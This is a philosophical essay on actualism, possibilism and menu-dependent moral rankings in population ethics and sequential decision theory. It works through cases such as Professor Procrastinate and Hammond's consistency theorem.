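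Kate has none, and stable actualism as stated so far doesn't cover her choice. Spencer considers two ways of completing it. On hardline actualism, nothing she can do is permissible. On hierarchical actualism, she must minimise regret, where an option's regret is how far it falls short of the highest value in its own row. Creating Jack and creating Jane both have a regret of 10, so she may do either. If Jane's life would be even worse than Jack's, Kate must create Jack.

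That advice is sensible, but it is doubtful whether an actualist can give it. To compare the two regrets, Kate has to weigh Jack's misery against Jane's, though only one of them will ever exist. Strict actualism seems to have ruled out this same comparison when she wanted to call the two options equally bad.

### Dependence on the choice and dependence on the menu

Normative variance can occur on a fixed menu, as it does with Joy. Conditions like α and β take the permissible options to depend only on the menu, so to apply them to strong actualism, we have to hold the agent's actual choice fixed. Suppose she in fact creates Joy, and we remove some of the options she did not take. The same people still exist, and adding up their welfare ranks the remaining options in the same complete and transitive order as before. Strong actualism therefore satisfies α and β for any given choice, because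 its ranking depends on what the agent does and not on what else she could have done.

On weak actualism, an option a is permissible from a menu S under this condition:

for every b in S, the people who exist in a have at least as much total welfare in a as in b

Weak actualism tests an option by comparing it with each alternative separately. If a passes on a large menu, it still passes when other options are removed, so weak actualism satisfies α. If a passes on each of two menus, it passes on their union, which gives γ. But the classical theorem about these conditions also assumes that some option is always permissible, and Kate's case violates that assumption. Jack's interests count against creating Jack, and Jane's count against creating Jane, so neither option is at least as good as the other, and neither is permissible.

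Hierarchical actualism always permits something, but it can violate α. Suppose we must create either Misery, with a welfare of −10, or another person, Moremisery, with −15. The regrets are 10 and 15, so we must create Misery. Now add an option that gives Misery a good life, with a welfare of 10, but also creates Dan, with −30:

| If we in fact create | Value of creating Misery alone | Value of creating Moremisery | Value of creating Misery and Dan | Regret |
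|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misery alone | −10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Moremisery | 0 | −15 | 0 | 15 |
| Misery and Dan | −10 | 0 | −20 | 20 |

No option has the highest value in its own row, so the rule for minimising regret applies, and it now requires us to create Moremisery. Misery's life is no worse than before. The only change is that she can now complain about missing a happy life, though Dan would have had a terrible life if she had lived it. The harm-minimising view had the same problem with Adam and Eve, and this result is no easier to accept.

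Spencer himself relies on a version of α to defend actualism against a different objection. Suppose we must create either Joy or Lesserjoy. Both would be happy, but Joy would be happier. On strong and stable actualism, we are obliged to create whichever one we do create. But many philosophers think we ought to create Joy. Hare, for one, holds that it sometimes matters how another person would have fared in someone's place, even if that other person never exists. This resembles Meacham's proposal to match different people across worlds.

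Spencer replies that anyone who accepts the procreative asymmetry should be suspicious of this. Suppose we decide separately whether to create Joy and whether to create Lesserjoy. We may leave Joy uncreated, and we may create Lesserjoy. If we may therefore combine these choices, we may create only Lesserjoy when we could instead create only Joy, both, or neither. A version of α for options that are permissible if chosen then implies that we may still create only Lesserjoy when the sole alternative is to create only Joy.

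Someone who accepts menu-dependence could reject the last step, but the earlier step looks weaker, because doing two things can be wrong even when each is permissible on its own. Horton's rescuer, for example, acts wrongly when he sacrifices his arms to save one child and leaves the other to die.

### Counting only those who exist whatever happens

Necessitarianism avoids normative variance in a different way. Which people exist in every available world does not depend on what the agent chooses. It does depend on the menu, and this can change how the view ranks two worlds that contain the same people:

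| World | Bob | Alice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| D | 8 | does not exist | 8 |

When only B and C are available, Bob and Alice both exist whatever happens. Both count, and the view chooses C. When D is added, Alice no longer exists in every available world, so only Bob counts. He does best in B, and the view chooses B:

C({B, C}) = {C}

C({B, C, D}) = {B}

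B is permissible from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which violates α. The view also violates γ, because someone who holds it chooses C over B and C over D in pairs, but does not choose C when all three are available. Nobody who holds the view would choose D, which is the worst world for Bob and has the lowest total, but Alice has 4 fewer units of welfare when D is available.

Alice exists in both B and C, so in choosing between them we are choosing how well a real person's life will go. A necessitarian might reply that if we could have chosen not to create Alice, we owe her nothing as long as her life is worth living. At most, this justifies refusing to count her absence against D. Parents can't ignore their daughter's interests just because they could have stayed childless. On the necessitarian's view, anyone who preferred B could also get it by proposing a plan on which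 Alice is never born.

The reversal comes from counting only people who exist in every world on the menu. When all the lives are good, Thomas's hard view instead compares two worlds at a time and counts everyone who exists in both. C then beats both B and D, and adding D changes nothing. Under weak actualism and possibilism, the agent should also choose C from either menu. The same is true under strong actualism unless she actually chooses D. In that case only Bob is actual, and she ought to have chosen B, though B would have been wrong if she had chosen it.

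Necessitarianism cannot explain the miserable half of the asymmetry either. If creating nobody is an option, Misery is absent from at least one available world, so her suffering does not count against creating her. Large policies also affect who meets whom and when they have children, so very few people not yet conceived will exist whichever policy a government chooses. In practice, the view comes close to counting only people who are already alive.

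### Worse for everyone who counts

One might at least expect actualism to be good for actual people. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, argues that it sometimes isn't. His target is a restriction he finds in W. V. Quine, who thought that the only future people whose interests matter are the actual ones, and he interprets it as strong actualism. In his main case, an agent can stop at once, so that only Alice exists, or continue to a second choice that affects both Alice and Bob:

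| What the agent does | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 3 | does not exist |
| Continues, then favours Bob | 2 | 5 |
| Continues, then favours Alice | 4 | 1 |

The agent will stop, but she knows that if she continued, she would favour Bob. That would be the right choice at that point, because both people would exist and the total would be 7 if she favoured Bob and 5 if she favoured Alice. At the first choice, Alice is the only actual person, because the agent will stop. Alice gets 3 if the agent stops and would get 2 if she continued, so the agent ought to stop. But Alice would have had 4 if the agent had continued and then favoured her. Following the theory at each step therefore leaves Alice, the only person whose interests count, with less than she would have had if the agent had gone against it both times.

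The order of the choices matters. Gustafsson notes that if the agent could pick any of the three outcomes in a single choice, there would only be normative variance. If she picked the outcome in which Alice exists alone, she ought to have picked the one that gives Alice 4. If she picked either of the others, only the one that favours Bob would be permissible.

An actualist could point out that if Alice had 4, Bob would exist too, and his interests would count. Gustafsson replies that Bob in fact never exists, so on this view he cannot be the reason Alice gets less. He also gives a case in which the better outcome contains no extra person. If the agent stops, only Alice exists, and she has 2. If the agent continued, the agent could bring about an outcome in which only Alice exists and has 3, but would instead create Bob, giving Alice 1 and Bob 7. By the same reasoning, the agent ought to stop.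 Alice then exists alone with 2 when she could have existed alone with 3.

In this second case, the advice depends on the stipulation that the agent would create Bob. If she would not create him, he would not be actual, and not creating him would be right on strong actualism, since Alice would then have 3 rather than 1. The first case is harder to answer, because Bob exists whatever the agent does at the second choice.

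The actualist might also object that nothing the agent does at the first choice can give Alice 4, when the agent has no control over what she will do later. Whether that is right depends on what we count as the agent's options. According to actualism about options, we judge her first choice by what she would in fact do next. But Gustafsson argues that it does not help to judge it instead by the best plan she could follow. The best plan for Alice is to continue and then favour her, so the agent ought to continue. At the second choice, the agent ought to favour Bob. Together, these choices would leave Alice with 2, which is worse for her than if the agent had stopped.

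Weak actualism does better here. At the first choice, stopping is permissible because Alice would get only 2 if the agent continued. Continuing is also permissible because the people who would then exist have a total of 7, compared with 3 if the agent stopped. Weak actualism allows the agent to leave Alice with 3 but does not require it. Gustafsson sets weak actualism aside because it conflicts with compelling principles about obligation, as it did in Kate's case. On possibilism, the agent ought to continue and favour Bob, whose gain explains why Alice gets only 2.

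### Whether merely possible people matter

Roberts (2017), in *Modal Ethics*, argues that merely possible people matter, and that we cannot judge even a world that leaves them out unless we consider how they would have fared. Her main case has the same structure as the earlier one about Ann and Ben. She describes two groups, but one person in each is enough:

| World | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 10 | does not exist |
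| w₂ | 11 | 1 |
| w₃ | 6 | 6 |

If w₁ and w₂ are the only options, w₁ looks wrong, because Ann could have had more and Ben would have had a life worth living. Roberts thinks that w₂ has a moral defect when w₃ is also available, since Ben gets 1 but could have had 6 without too great a loss to Ann. In that case, w₁ may be no worse than w₂ and may be permissible to choose. But an actualist judging w₁ counts only Ann, who does better in w₂, and so has to condemn w₁. Roberts concludes that Ben matters even if he never exists.

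It does not follow that we should create Ben. Roberts holds that everyone matters, but that a loss has moral significance only if the person exists in the world where she suffers it. She calls this principle about losses variabilism. Ben's loss of 6 in w₁ has no significance because he does not exist there, but his loss of 5 in w₂, where he does exist, counts against w₂. Ann loses 1 in w₁ and 5 in w₃. Variabilism allows possibilists about people to keep the procreative asymmetry. Like the harm-minimising view, it makes the comparison between w₁ and w₂ depend on whether w₃ is available.

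Roberts applies this to the goodness of worlds as well as to the permissibility of choices. She avoids contradiction with what she calls the accessibility axiom, that if agents in one world can bring about another, that ability is part of the first world. A version of w₁ without the ability is therefore a different world. Consistency is then trivial, as she says, but for the same reason that α became empty once worlds included their menus. Roberts (2017), in *Is a person-affecting solution to the nonidentity problem impossible?*, defends the underlying claim, that whether one world is worse than another can depend on a third, against two objections from the theory of value. Even if this claim is consistent, we need a reason to believe that Ben's possible loss affects how good w₁ is, and not just whether Ann can complain about it.

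An actualist can accept that w₁ is wrong. On weak actualism, Ann's interests rule out w₁ because she has 11 in w₂. The totals in w₂ and w₃ are equal, so anyone who gives some weight to equality will rule out w₂ on behalf of Ann and Ben together, which leaves only w₃. Spencer discusses a version of the case in which Ann and Ben get 5 each in w₃, and says that hierarchical actualism also requires w₃ if it is better than w₂ from the perspective of the people who would exist in each.

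This answer has implausible consequences. If w₁ and w₃ are the only options, weak actualism permits both, so one may leave Ann with 10. Adding w₂, which is itself impermissible, makes it obligatory to create Ben and take 4 from Ann. The same thing happens in the larger case that was a problem for Thomas's rule, where weak actualism also requires a thousand lives at 4 instead of ten at 100.

The actualist's reasoning is weak where it uses w₂ to condemn w₁. If we chose w₁, Ann could complain that she might have had 11 in w₂. But if we chose w₂, Ben would exist too, and counting his interests as well as Ann's would require us to move on to w₃, where Ann has only 6. An actualist can therefore reason by backward induction, starting from where each such series of moves would end. Moving from w₁ to w₂ for Ann's sake would end at w₃, which is worse for her than w₁, so w₁ is permissible. So is w₃,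 because its people have no reason to leave it, but w₂ is not.

This seems closer to the spirit of actualism than requiring w₃, since it protects Ann from a complaint that would leave her worse off. It still uses Ben's interests, but only to work out where a complaint on Ann's behalf would lead. But the moves are imaginary, and Ann could say that nobody would have forced us to go on to w₃ if we had chosen w₂. The actualist has to answer that Ann cannot complain about missing an option that we could not have justified to the people in it.

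The repair also makes weak actualism inconsistent across menus. When only w₁ and w₂ are available, moving to w₂ on Ann's behalf prompts no further move, so w₁ is impermissible. Adding w₃ makes w₁ permissible, which violates α. Backward induction doesn't help Kate either, because the series of complaints never ends. Jack's interests would lead her to create Jane, and Jane's would lead her back to creating Jack.

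## Which worlds count as options when they depend on one's own later choices

If the ranking of two worlds can depend on the menu, we need to know what is on the menu. The polite guest can see her options in the basket. The menu is harder to identify when one choice leads to another, because the resulting world depends partly on what the agent does later. If she could reach a world but never would, it is unclear whether that world is one of her options.

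Actualists and possibilists about options have debated this since the 1970s.

### Professor Procrastinate

Holly Goldman, who now publishes as Holly Smith, introduced the standard example in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, built a theory around it. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. The possible results, from best to worst, are these:

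| What the professor does | What the student gets |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | A first-rate job offer |
| Declines, so the student gets mediocre comments from someone else | A second-rate job offer |
| Accepts and does not write the review | No job offer |

The professor is able to write the review. But if he accepted, he would freely put it off and never write it.

Actualists think he ought to decline. Their main premise is that we should judge an act by what would happen if the agent did it, including what he would freely do afterwards. If he accepted, the student would get no offer, which is worse than the second-rate offer the student would get if he declined.

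Possibilists think he ought to accept. Their main premise is that one ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action one can take over the rest of one's life. His best course is to accept and write the review. He would fail to write it only because of his own later choice, so on this view his failure is no reason to decline.

Actualists and possibilists agree about how good each result is, what the professor can do and what he would do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about which of the things he can do are relevant options. In effect, actualists count only the second and third rows of the table as options, while possibilists count all three.

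### What he ought to do, relative to a set of options

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists about how to evaluate options, but they think the options to compare depend on the question. To decide whether the professor ought to accept, they compare accepting with declining and conclude that he ought to decline. To decide what he ought to do over the whole period, they compare complete courses of action and conclude that he ought to accept and write the review.

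He cannot both decline and accept and write the review. Jackson and Pargetter reply that incompatible requirements are a problem only when they come from the same set of options. They also point out that he can avoid violating any requirement. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write it if he accepted, so he would not be obliged to decline. He therefore has the obligation to decline only if he is not going to do the best he can, which makes it a case of normative variance.

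One drawback of this theory is that Jackson and Pargetter must reject the principle that anyone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A. The professor ought to accept and write, but it is false that he ought to accept. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) raises another difficulty, which arises if it is overwhelmingly likely but not certain that he would not write the review. Even if he accepted and wrote it, his failure would still have been overwhelmingly likely, so he would still have had decisive reason to decline. He therefore could not do everything he ought to do. The post concludes that only single acts can be obligatory, because nobody can perform a whole sequence of acts at once in response to reasons.

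"Relative to a set of options" may sound like menu-dependence, but a fixed ranking is enough to produce both of Jackson and Pargetter's verdicts:

C({decline, accept and not write}) = {decline}

C({accept and write, decline, accept and not write}) = {accept and write}

Declining is right on the smaller menu but wrong on the larger one because the larger one contains a better option. This violates none of the conditions on choice, just as someone who prefers mangoes to apples violates none by eating an apple when the mangoes have run out.

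It can still be unclear which set of options to use. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and would kill someone if he did not gamble. If we compare gambling only with what he would do instead, he ought to gamble, even though he could go to work. Ralph Wedgwood argues that the comparison should include every specific act available, even when we are asking about only one of them. The post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) replies that the disagreement is only about what the question means, since everyone accepts that gambling is better than killing and that the man ought to go to work. That is a good reply if the ranking is fixed. But if the option of going to work could change how gambling compares with killing, the disagreement would be about more than what the question means.

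### Objections to each side

The usual objection to actualism is that it excuses people because of their own faults. The professor escapes an obligation to help the student only because he is disposed to neglect it. Worse, actualism implies that a murderer ought to kill one person today if he would otherwise kill ten tomorrow, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualists can reply that refraining today begins both the best and the worst courses open to him, and that he would follow the worst.

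The usual objection to possibilism is that acting on it can lead to the worst result. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, describe a woman who could go to her former partner's wedding and stay sober, which would be best for everyone. But if she went, she would drink no matter what she had decided beforehand, then drive home drunk and kill three pedestrians. According to possibilism, she still ought to go.

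Possibilists answer that she also has a conditional obligation. She ought to go and stay sober, but if she is not going to stay sober, she ought to decline. Pummer's advice to the rescuer who will not save everyone had the same form. Adding the conditional obligation makes possibilism easier to accept, but if she knows she would drink, only that obligation helps her decide how to answer the invitation.

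Advice raises a similar problem. A friend who knows the professor well should tell him to decline, which suggests that he ought to decline. Fred Feldman replies that the best advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right. This explains what the friend should say, but it doesn't help with the same question when the professor might ask it of himself, because he is not trying to trick anyone.

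Christopher Woodard adds a case in which only the agent's own interests matter. A woman who is afraid of flying could buy a plane ticket and take the flight, but if she bought the ticket, she would not board, so buying it seems foolish. Michael Zimmerman answers that possibilists can treat prudence and morality alike, because both depend on what the agent can control. That is consistent, but it implies that she ought to buy a ticket she will not use.

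Possibilism can also excuse people's faults. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson imagine Andy, who can spend tonight either playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. He could give his spare money to charity tomorrow in either case, and both courses would be equally good. But he will give the money only if he reads Singer. Possibilism permits him to play video games, since one of the best courses open to him starts that way, while actualism requires him to read.

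### What the agent can settle now

Several philosophers take a middle position and hold the agent's later acts fixed only if she cannot settle them now. Goldman came to such a view by thinking about simultaneous acts. A driver in a tunnel is behind a slow truck. She is going to change lanes, which is illegal and will disrupt traffic, and she is not going to accelerate. Since she is going to change lanes, it would be better if she accelerated, because that would disrupt traffic less. Since she is not going to accelerate, it would be better if she stayed in her lane. But if she both accelerated and stayed in her lane, she would hit the back of the truck.

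Goldman concluded that we should compare complete combinations of what the agent could do, without holding fixed anything she is freely doing at that moment. The best combination is to stay in her lane without accelerating. For courses of action that take time, Goldman's revised view is that an agent can do something later, in the relevant sense, if she would do it provided she wanted to now.

Douglas Portmore developed a related view called securitism. Roughly, a course of action is an option if there are intentions and permissible attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, that would lead the agent to carry it out if she had them now. Suppose that if the professor accepted, he would do so without intending to write the review, but that if he decided now to accept and write it, he would do both. On a simple actualist view he ought to decline, because accepting would turn out badly. On Goldman's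 view and Portmore's, he ought to accept and write the review. If he would fail to write it whatever he wanted, believed and intended today, then on both views he ought to decline.

Cohen and Timmerman (2016) argue in *Actualism Has Control Issues* that actualists need some restriction of this kind. Their example is a sadistic doctor, Suzy, whose patient needs two injections. Two doses of a complete cure would give him a long life, and two doses of a partial cure would give him half as long. Anything else would kill him. Suzy will in fact give him nothing. If she started the partial cure, she would finish it, but if she started the complete cure, she would withhold the second dose.

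Actualists hold that she ought to start the partial cure, even though she is not going to give a first dose at all. But they excuse her from starting the complete cure because she would not finish it. If she has the same control now over both doses, Cohen and Timmerman see no moral reason to treat her not finishing differently from her not starting. An actualist could say that only her not finishing affects the consequences of the first injection. Cohen and Timmerman reply that an agent's own act should not count as a mere consequence when she has just as much control over it as over the act we are judging.

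Cohen and Timmerman suggest that actualists should count as an option whatever the agent could bring about by forming some intention now. If Suzy could resolve to give both doses of the complete cure and would keep to it, she ought to. If no such resolution would work, she ought to start the partial cure. They do not endorse this view, but they think it is better than ordinary actualism.

Cohen and Timmerman also think this view is better than Portmore's, because of cases like that of General Ripper, who can press a button at 12:01 and again at 12:02. If he presses it both times, nothing happens. If he never presses it, an innocent man gets an electric shock. If he presses it only once, the man gets the shock and the world is destroyed. Ripper wants the man to suffer so badly that no intention he could form at noon would make him press the button at 12:02. But if he had decent desires, he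 would press it both times. Portmore's view therefore counts pressing twice as an option and requires Ripper to press at 12:01, which would destroy the world because he would not press again at 12:02. If his options include only what he could achieve by forming an intention, he ought not to press at all. Cohen and Timmerman argue that his options should be limited in this way because people cannot change their desires simply by deciding to.

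Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, defend a hybrid of actualism and possibilism with two moral "oughts". The first concerns the best course the agent could take over time, and the second guides her present choice and depends on what she can now ensure. If the professor would not write the review whatever he now resolved to do, he ought in the first sense to accept and write it, and in the second sense to decline. Jackson and Pargetter also accept both statements, but critics object that their theory does not settle which one he should act on. The hybrid view settles this but requires an additional kind of "ought".

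Restricting the menu to what the agent can settle now has a surprising consequence, which Jacob Ross called the nonratifiability problem. Cohen and Timmerman illustrate it with another version of the wedding. Suppose the results have these values:

| What the woman does | Value |
|---|---|
| Goes to the wedding and stays sober | 20 |
| Declines and does research at home | 15 |
| Declines and plays video games at home | 5 |
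| Goes to the wedding and drinks | −20 |

Whatever she wants or resolves this morning, she would drink if she went and play video games if she stayed at home. The best option she can settle on now is therefore to stay at home and play video games, and she ought to do so according to both actualism and securitism. But once she is at home, she will be able to do research just by deciding to, and then she ought to do that instead. So this morning's obligation to play video games tonight will lapse before tonight, even if she does nothing wrong in the meantime.

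Her menu can therefore grow. If it includes only what she can settle now, research is missing from it in the morning and present in the evening, whereas for a possibilist her own choices can only remove worlds from it. If her ranking is fixed, the new option is just added to the order, but if her ranking depends on the menu, adding it could also reverse the order of two worlds that were on the menu all along.

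### The same two worlds on two menus

The worlds w₁, w₂ and w₃ illustrate how this dispute affects a menu-dependent ranking. Ann has 10 in w₁, where Ben never exists. In w₂ she has 11 and Ben has 1, and in w₃ they have 5 each. Suppose an agent can either take w₁ now or go on to a second choice between w₂ and w₃, where she would pick w₂.

An actualist includes only the worlds that would follow from each act, so the menu is {w₁, w₂}. On the harm-minimising view, w₂ contains no harm and w₁ contains a harm of 1, so the agent ought to go on. A possibilist includes every world the agent could achieve, so w₃ is on the menu too. This raises the harm in w₂ to 4 and leaves the harm in w₁ at 1, so she ought to take w₁.

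Both sides know that going on would lead to w₂ and stopping would lead to w₁. They disagree because they rank these two worlds differently. In the professor's case, however, everyone ranked the three results in the same order.

No such disagreement can arise with a fixed ranking. Every world on the actualist's menu is also on the possibilist's, and removing worlds from a menu does not change the order of the rest. So if the best world on the possibilist's menu is also on the actualist's, it is the best there too, as α requires, and both sides recommend the act that leads to it. They can disagree only when the best world on the possibilist's menu is one that the agent could reach but would not.

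Suppose the ranking is always w₂ first, w₁ second and w₃ last, which is how the harm-minimising view ranks them in pairs. If the agent would pick w₂ at the second choice, the actualist and the possibilist both say she should go on. If she would perversely pick w₃, the actualist says she should stop at w₁, and the possibilist says she should go on and pick w₂. They disagree about what she ought to do now but agree on the ranking. On the harm-minimising view, by contrast, w₁ is the best world on the larger menu and she can reach it just by stopping, yet the actualist says she should go on.

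A believer in menu-dependence therefore has to decide which menu determines the ranking. The actualist's menu seems wrong if the ranking is supposed to reflect people's complaints. The rich couple, for example, plan to have a child and leave it poor. If they would never share their money, the actualist's menu contains no world in which the child is comfortable, so their selfishness would leave the child with no more complaint than a poor couple's child has.

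We can use one menu to rank worlds and another to judge acts. The agent could rank worlds by comparing them with everything she could achieve, then judge each act by the world it would actually lead to. Handfield's idea that x is better than y given a set q allows this, because q can be larger than the set of worlds her present acts would lead to. On this approach, the rich couple cannot escape the child's complaint, the professor still ought to decline, and the agent in the two-step choice ought to take w₁. This seems the most natural approach for someone who thinks that complaints depend on what the agent could have done.

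It does, however, give full weight to w₃, which the harm-minimising view rejects in favour of w₂. A third possibility, which resembles Otsuka's restriction to genuine moral options, is to count only worlds the agent could reach by choosing rightly at every later step. This would keep the comfortable child on the rich couple's menu, assuming they ought to share, but it would remove w₃ from the other menu, so the agent ought to go on to w₂. This threatens to be circular, because the menu would depend on what is right, which itself depends on the menu, but we can avoid the circularity here by starting with the last choice. At that point w₂ contains less harm than w₃, whether or not we still count w₁.

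The middle positions give a stranger result if we use their menus for the ranking. Suppose the menu includes whatever the agent could achieve by forming an intention now. Whether it includes w₃ then depends on whether she could resolve to pick w₃ and would keep that resolution. If she became better at keeping resolutions, w₂ would go from better than w₁ to worse, even though she has no intention of picking w₃. With a fixed ranking, more willpower could give her more options but could not change the order of w₁ and w₂.

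### Ability and belief

All these views assume that an option must be something the agent can do. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, explains the relevant sense of "can" by contrasting a hiker at a junction with someone who has fallen out of a helicopter. Which way the hiker turns depends on her beliefs and desires and the decision they lead to, but nothing the other person decides will stop the fall. Roughly, an agent can do something if some decision available to her would bring it about. Without this condition, decision theory might recommend something the hiker can't do, such as flying.

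Schwarz adds that the description of an option should not include information the agent lacks. Suppose someone finds a bush whose berries might be blueberries or might be poisonous. If they are blueberries, she can eat a blueberry, but her option should be described as eating a berry from that bush. Describing it as eating a blueberry would leave the risk of poison out of her calculation.

Some philosophers go further and make the options depend on the agent's point of view. In *Options for Decision Theory*, Mullen (2018) argues that a person's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make. On this view, the professor can decide to accept and write the review, but writing it next week is not one of his options. He has to predict whether he will write it, much as he might predict the weather. This view favours the actualist and middle positions over possibilism.

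Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues against Brian Hedden's view that an agent's options depend only on her mental state. Hedden worries that if a woman who can ford a creek had different options from her mental duplicate, who is at a different creek and cannot ford it, neither could be sure what her options were. Koon replies that anyone could have a mental duplicate who is about to be hit by an unseen bus and has no time to do anything. If options require ability, that duplicate has no options, and if options also depend only on mental state, neither does anyone else. Koon keeps the ability requirement and concludes that people can be wrong about what their options are.

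An option the agent doesn't know about is at most a missed opportunity if her ranking is fixed, but if her ranking depends on the menu, it could also change how the options she does know about compare. Suppose a merchant is selling rice in the next village, but the farmer who minimises her largest regret has never heard of him. If her menu includes everything she can plant, she ought to plant barley, though she can't work this out. If it includes only what she believes she can plant, she ought to plant wheat. The second answer is better, because minimax regret is supposed to guide people who must choose without knowing all the facts.

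But if the agent could have given Ben 5, he can complain that he missed out on it whether or not she noticed the opportunity, though her ignorance might excuse her. So whether ability or belief determines the menu may depend on why the menu is supposed to matter.

The agent might also be unsure whether w₃ is achievable. Let p be the probability that it is, and suppose she ranks worlds by comparing them with everything she could achieve. The harm in w₁ is 1 either way. The harm in w₂ is 4 if w₃ is achievable and 0 if it is not, so its expected harm is 4p. If she minimises expected harm, she should choose w₁ whenever p is greater than 1/4, even though she is certain she would never choose w₃.

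## Menu-dependent preferences in a sequence of choices

The available options can change while an agent is still deciding. If her ranking is fixed, she has to change her plans only when she loses the option she wanted or gains a better one. If her ranking depends on the menu, she may also have to change them when an option she never wanted is added or removed. Critics argue that she will then undermine her own plans, and may even pay for something she could have kept for free.

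### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A decision tree represents a sequence of choices. The agent chooses at each choice node, and the branches leading from it are the available acts. At a chance node, an event such as a coin toss or the weather determines which branch comes next. A subtree is any node together with everything that follows it.

In *Rational choice*, Arif Ahmed describes a guest whose preferences about how much wine to drink depend on which amounts are available. She would choose one glass if she could have none, one or two, but if only two of these amounts were available, she would choose the larger. At a party, someone offers her a glass, and if she accepts, she can then stop or have a second.

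A naive chooser considers every outcome she could reach, plans for the best one, and starts on the plan without asking whether she will keep to it. She accepts the first glass, intending to stop there. Once she has accepted it, her only options are one glass and two, so she has two.

A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and plans around them. She sees that she would have a second glass, so she is choosing between none and two, and she accepts the first glass because she prefers two to none. If the host had offered beforehand to serve her only one glass, she would have agreed, even though only her own later choice keeps her from stopping at one. She uses backward induction, which means she starts with the last choices in the tree, works out what she would do there, and treats each earlier choice as a choice between the results.

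A resolute chooser makes a plan at the start and keeps to it, even when she would have chosen differently without it, so she has one glass. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) adds a fourth type, the myopic chooser, who treats each choice as if it were the only one she would ever make.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond gave the best-known argument that choices in decision trees must follow a single ranking. He first wrote about sequences of choice in the 1970s, in a setting without risk, and added risk and uncertainty in 1988, as Lotito recounts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. Grilo (2026) summarizes Hammond's 1988 paper in a post of the same name, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, and Hammond approved the summary.

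The theorem is about rules that specify which acts are acceptable at each choice node, where at least one act must be acceptable. It has three main premises. Consequentialism requires that if two trees make the same outcomes achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same outcomes in both. Consistency requires that the agent treat a subtree as she would if it were the whole problem. Finally, the rule must cover every finite tree one could build from the outcomes.

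In trees without chance nodes, α follows from consequentialism and consistency. Suppose x is acceptable from a menu T, and S is a proper subset of T that contains x. Consider a tree in which the agent either takes one of the options in T outside S or moves on to a choice from S. This tree can lead to exactly the outcomes in T, so by consequentialism acceptable behaviour can lead to x. The agent can reach x only by moving on to S and choosing it there, so by consistency x is acceptable from S alone, as α requires.

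Suppose y is also acceptable from S. The agent can acceptably move on to S and then acceptably choose y, so acceptable behaviour can lead to y. Consequentialism then implies that y is acceptable from T, which gives β. The classical theorem about α and β implies that one complete and transitive ordering generates all the agent's choices.

When the decision tree includes chance nodes, the same premises also imply the independence axiom, according to which mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third never reverses their order. If it is also true that small changes in the odds never make an acceptable act abruptly unacceptable, the agent must maximise expected utility.

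The ordering can be complete even if the agent finds some options incomparable. As Grilo points out in reply to a reader, someone who finds two options incomparable and picks one arbitrarily behaves just like someone who finds them equally good, and the theorem does not distinguish between them.

Anyone with menu-dependent preferences must reject at least one premise. Two well-known critics reject consistency. Mark Machina, who uses the name "consequentialism" for what Hammond calls consistency, argued in 1989 that risks a person has already borne can still matter. He imagined a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother still prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. His mother can answer that he has had his chance. If she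 had to treat the rest of the tree as a new problem, she would have to keep tossing forever.

Edward McClennen argued on practical grounds that it can be rational to let an earlier plan guide a later choice. A resolute chooser often does better by her own standards than a sophisticated one, who gives up gains or pays to restrict her later options because she cannot trust herself to follow her plan.

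Hammond replies to Machina that the description of the outcomes should include anything that ought to affect the decision. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" would then be a separate outcome. But this makes the premise that the rule covers every tree harder to defend, because no tree without a toss could contain that outcome.

Rejecting consistency is not unusual among theories of choice. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) examines the closely related condition that a subtree's solution should not depend on the larger tree around it. Maximising expected utility is almost the only choice function that satisfies this condition in general, though others can satisfy it for trees of restricted shape.

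### The same three worlds in two steps

On the harm-minimising view, w₁ is the only permissible world when w₁, w₂ and w₃ are all available, but w₂ is preferred to either of the others in a pair. Suppose the agent can either take one of the worlds at once or go on to a choice between the other two.

| First choice | Second choice | Sophisticated | Naive | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ or go on | w₂ or w₃ | w₂ | w₁ | w₁ |
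| w₂ or go on | w₁ or w₃ | w₂ | w₁ | w₁ |
| w₃ or go on | w₁ or w₂ | w₂ | w₂ | w₁ |

The sophisticated chooser in this table counts as options only the worlds her acts would lead to, given what she would do later. In the first row, she would pick w₂ at the second choice, so she compares w₁ with w₂ and goes on. In the second row, she would pick w₁ later, so she takes w₂ now. In the third row, she goes on and picks w₂. She ends with w₂ in every row, although she would have picked w₁ if she had chosen from all three worlds at once.

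The naive chooser always aims for w₁. She fails in the third row because w₃ is no longer available by the time she can take w₁, and without w₃ she prefers w₂. A sophisticated chooser who made her first choice by comparing everything she could achieve would get the same results as the naive one.

Ending with w₂ is not obviously bad, since w₂ is chosen over each of the other two worlds when only that pair is available. The problem for the harm-minimising view is that the right world depends on whether somebody splits the decision in two. If Ben gets a life in w₂ only because the agent filled in two forms instead of one, it is hard to see what that has to do with harm.

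### Paying to switch and paying to switch back

Suppose the agent orders one of the three worlds, which will come about on Friday, and can change her order until then. Each change reduces her welfare by 0.1 units, which counts as harm like any other loss. On Monday all three worlds are available and she orders w₁. On Tuesday w₃ becomes unavailable. The harm in w₁ is then 1 and the harm in w₂ is 0, so she accepts the loss of 0.1 units and switches to w₂. On Wednesday w₃ becomes available again, which raises the harm in w₂ to 4, so she accepts a second loss of 0.1 units and switches back to w₁.

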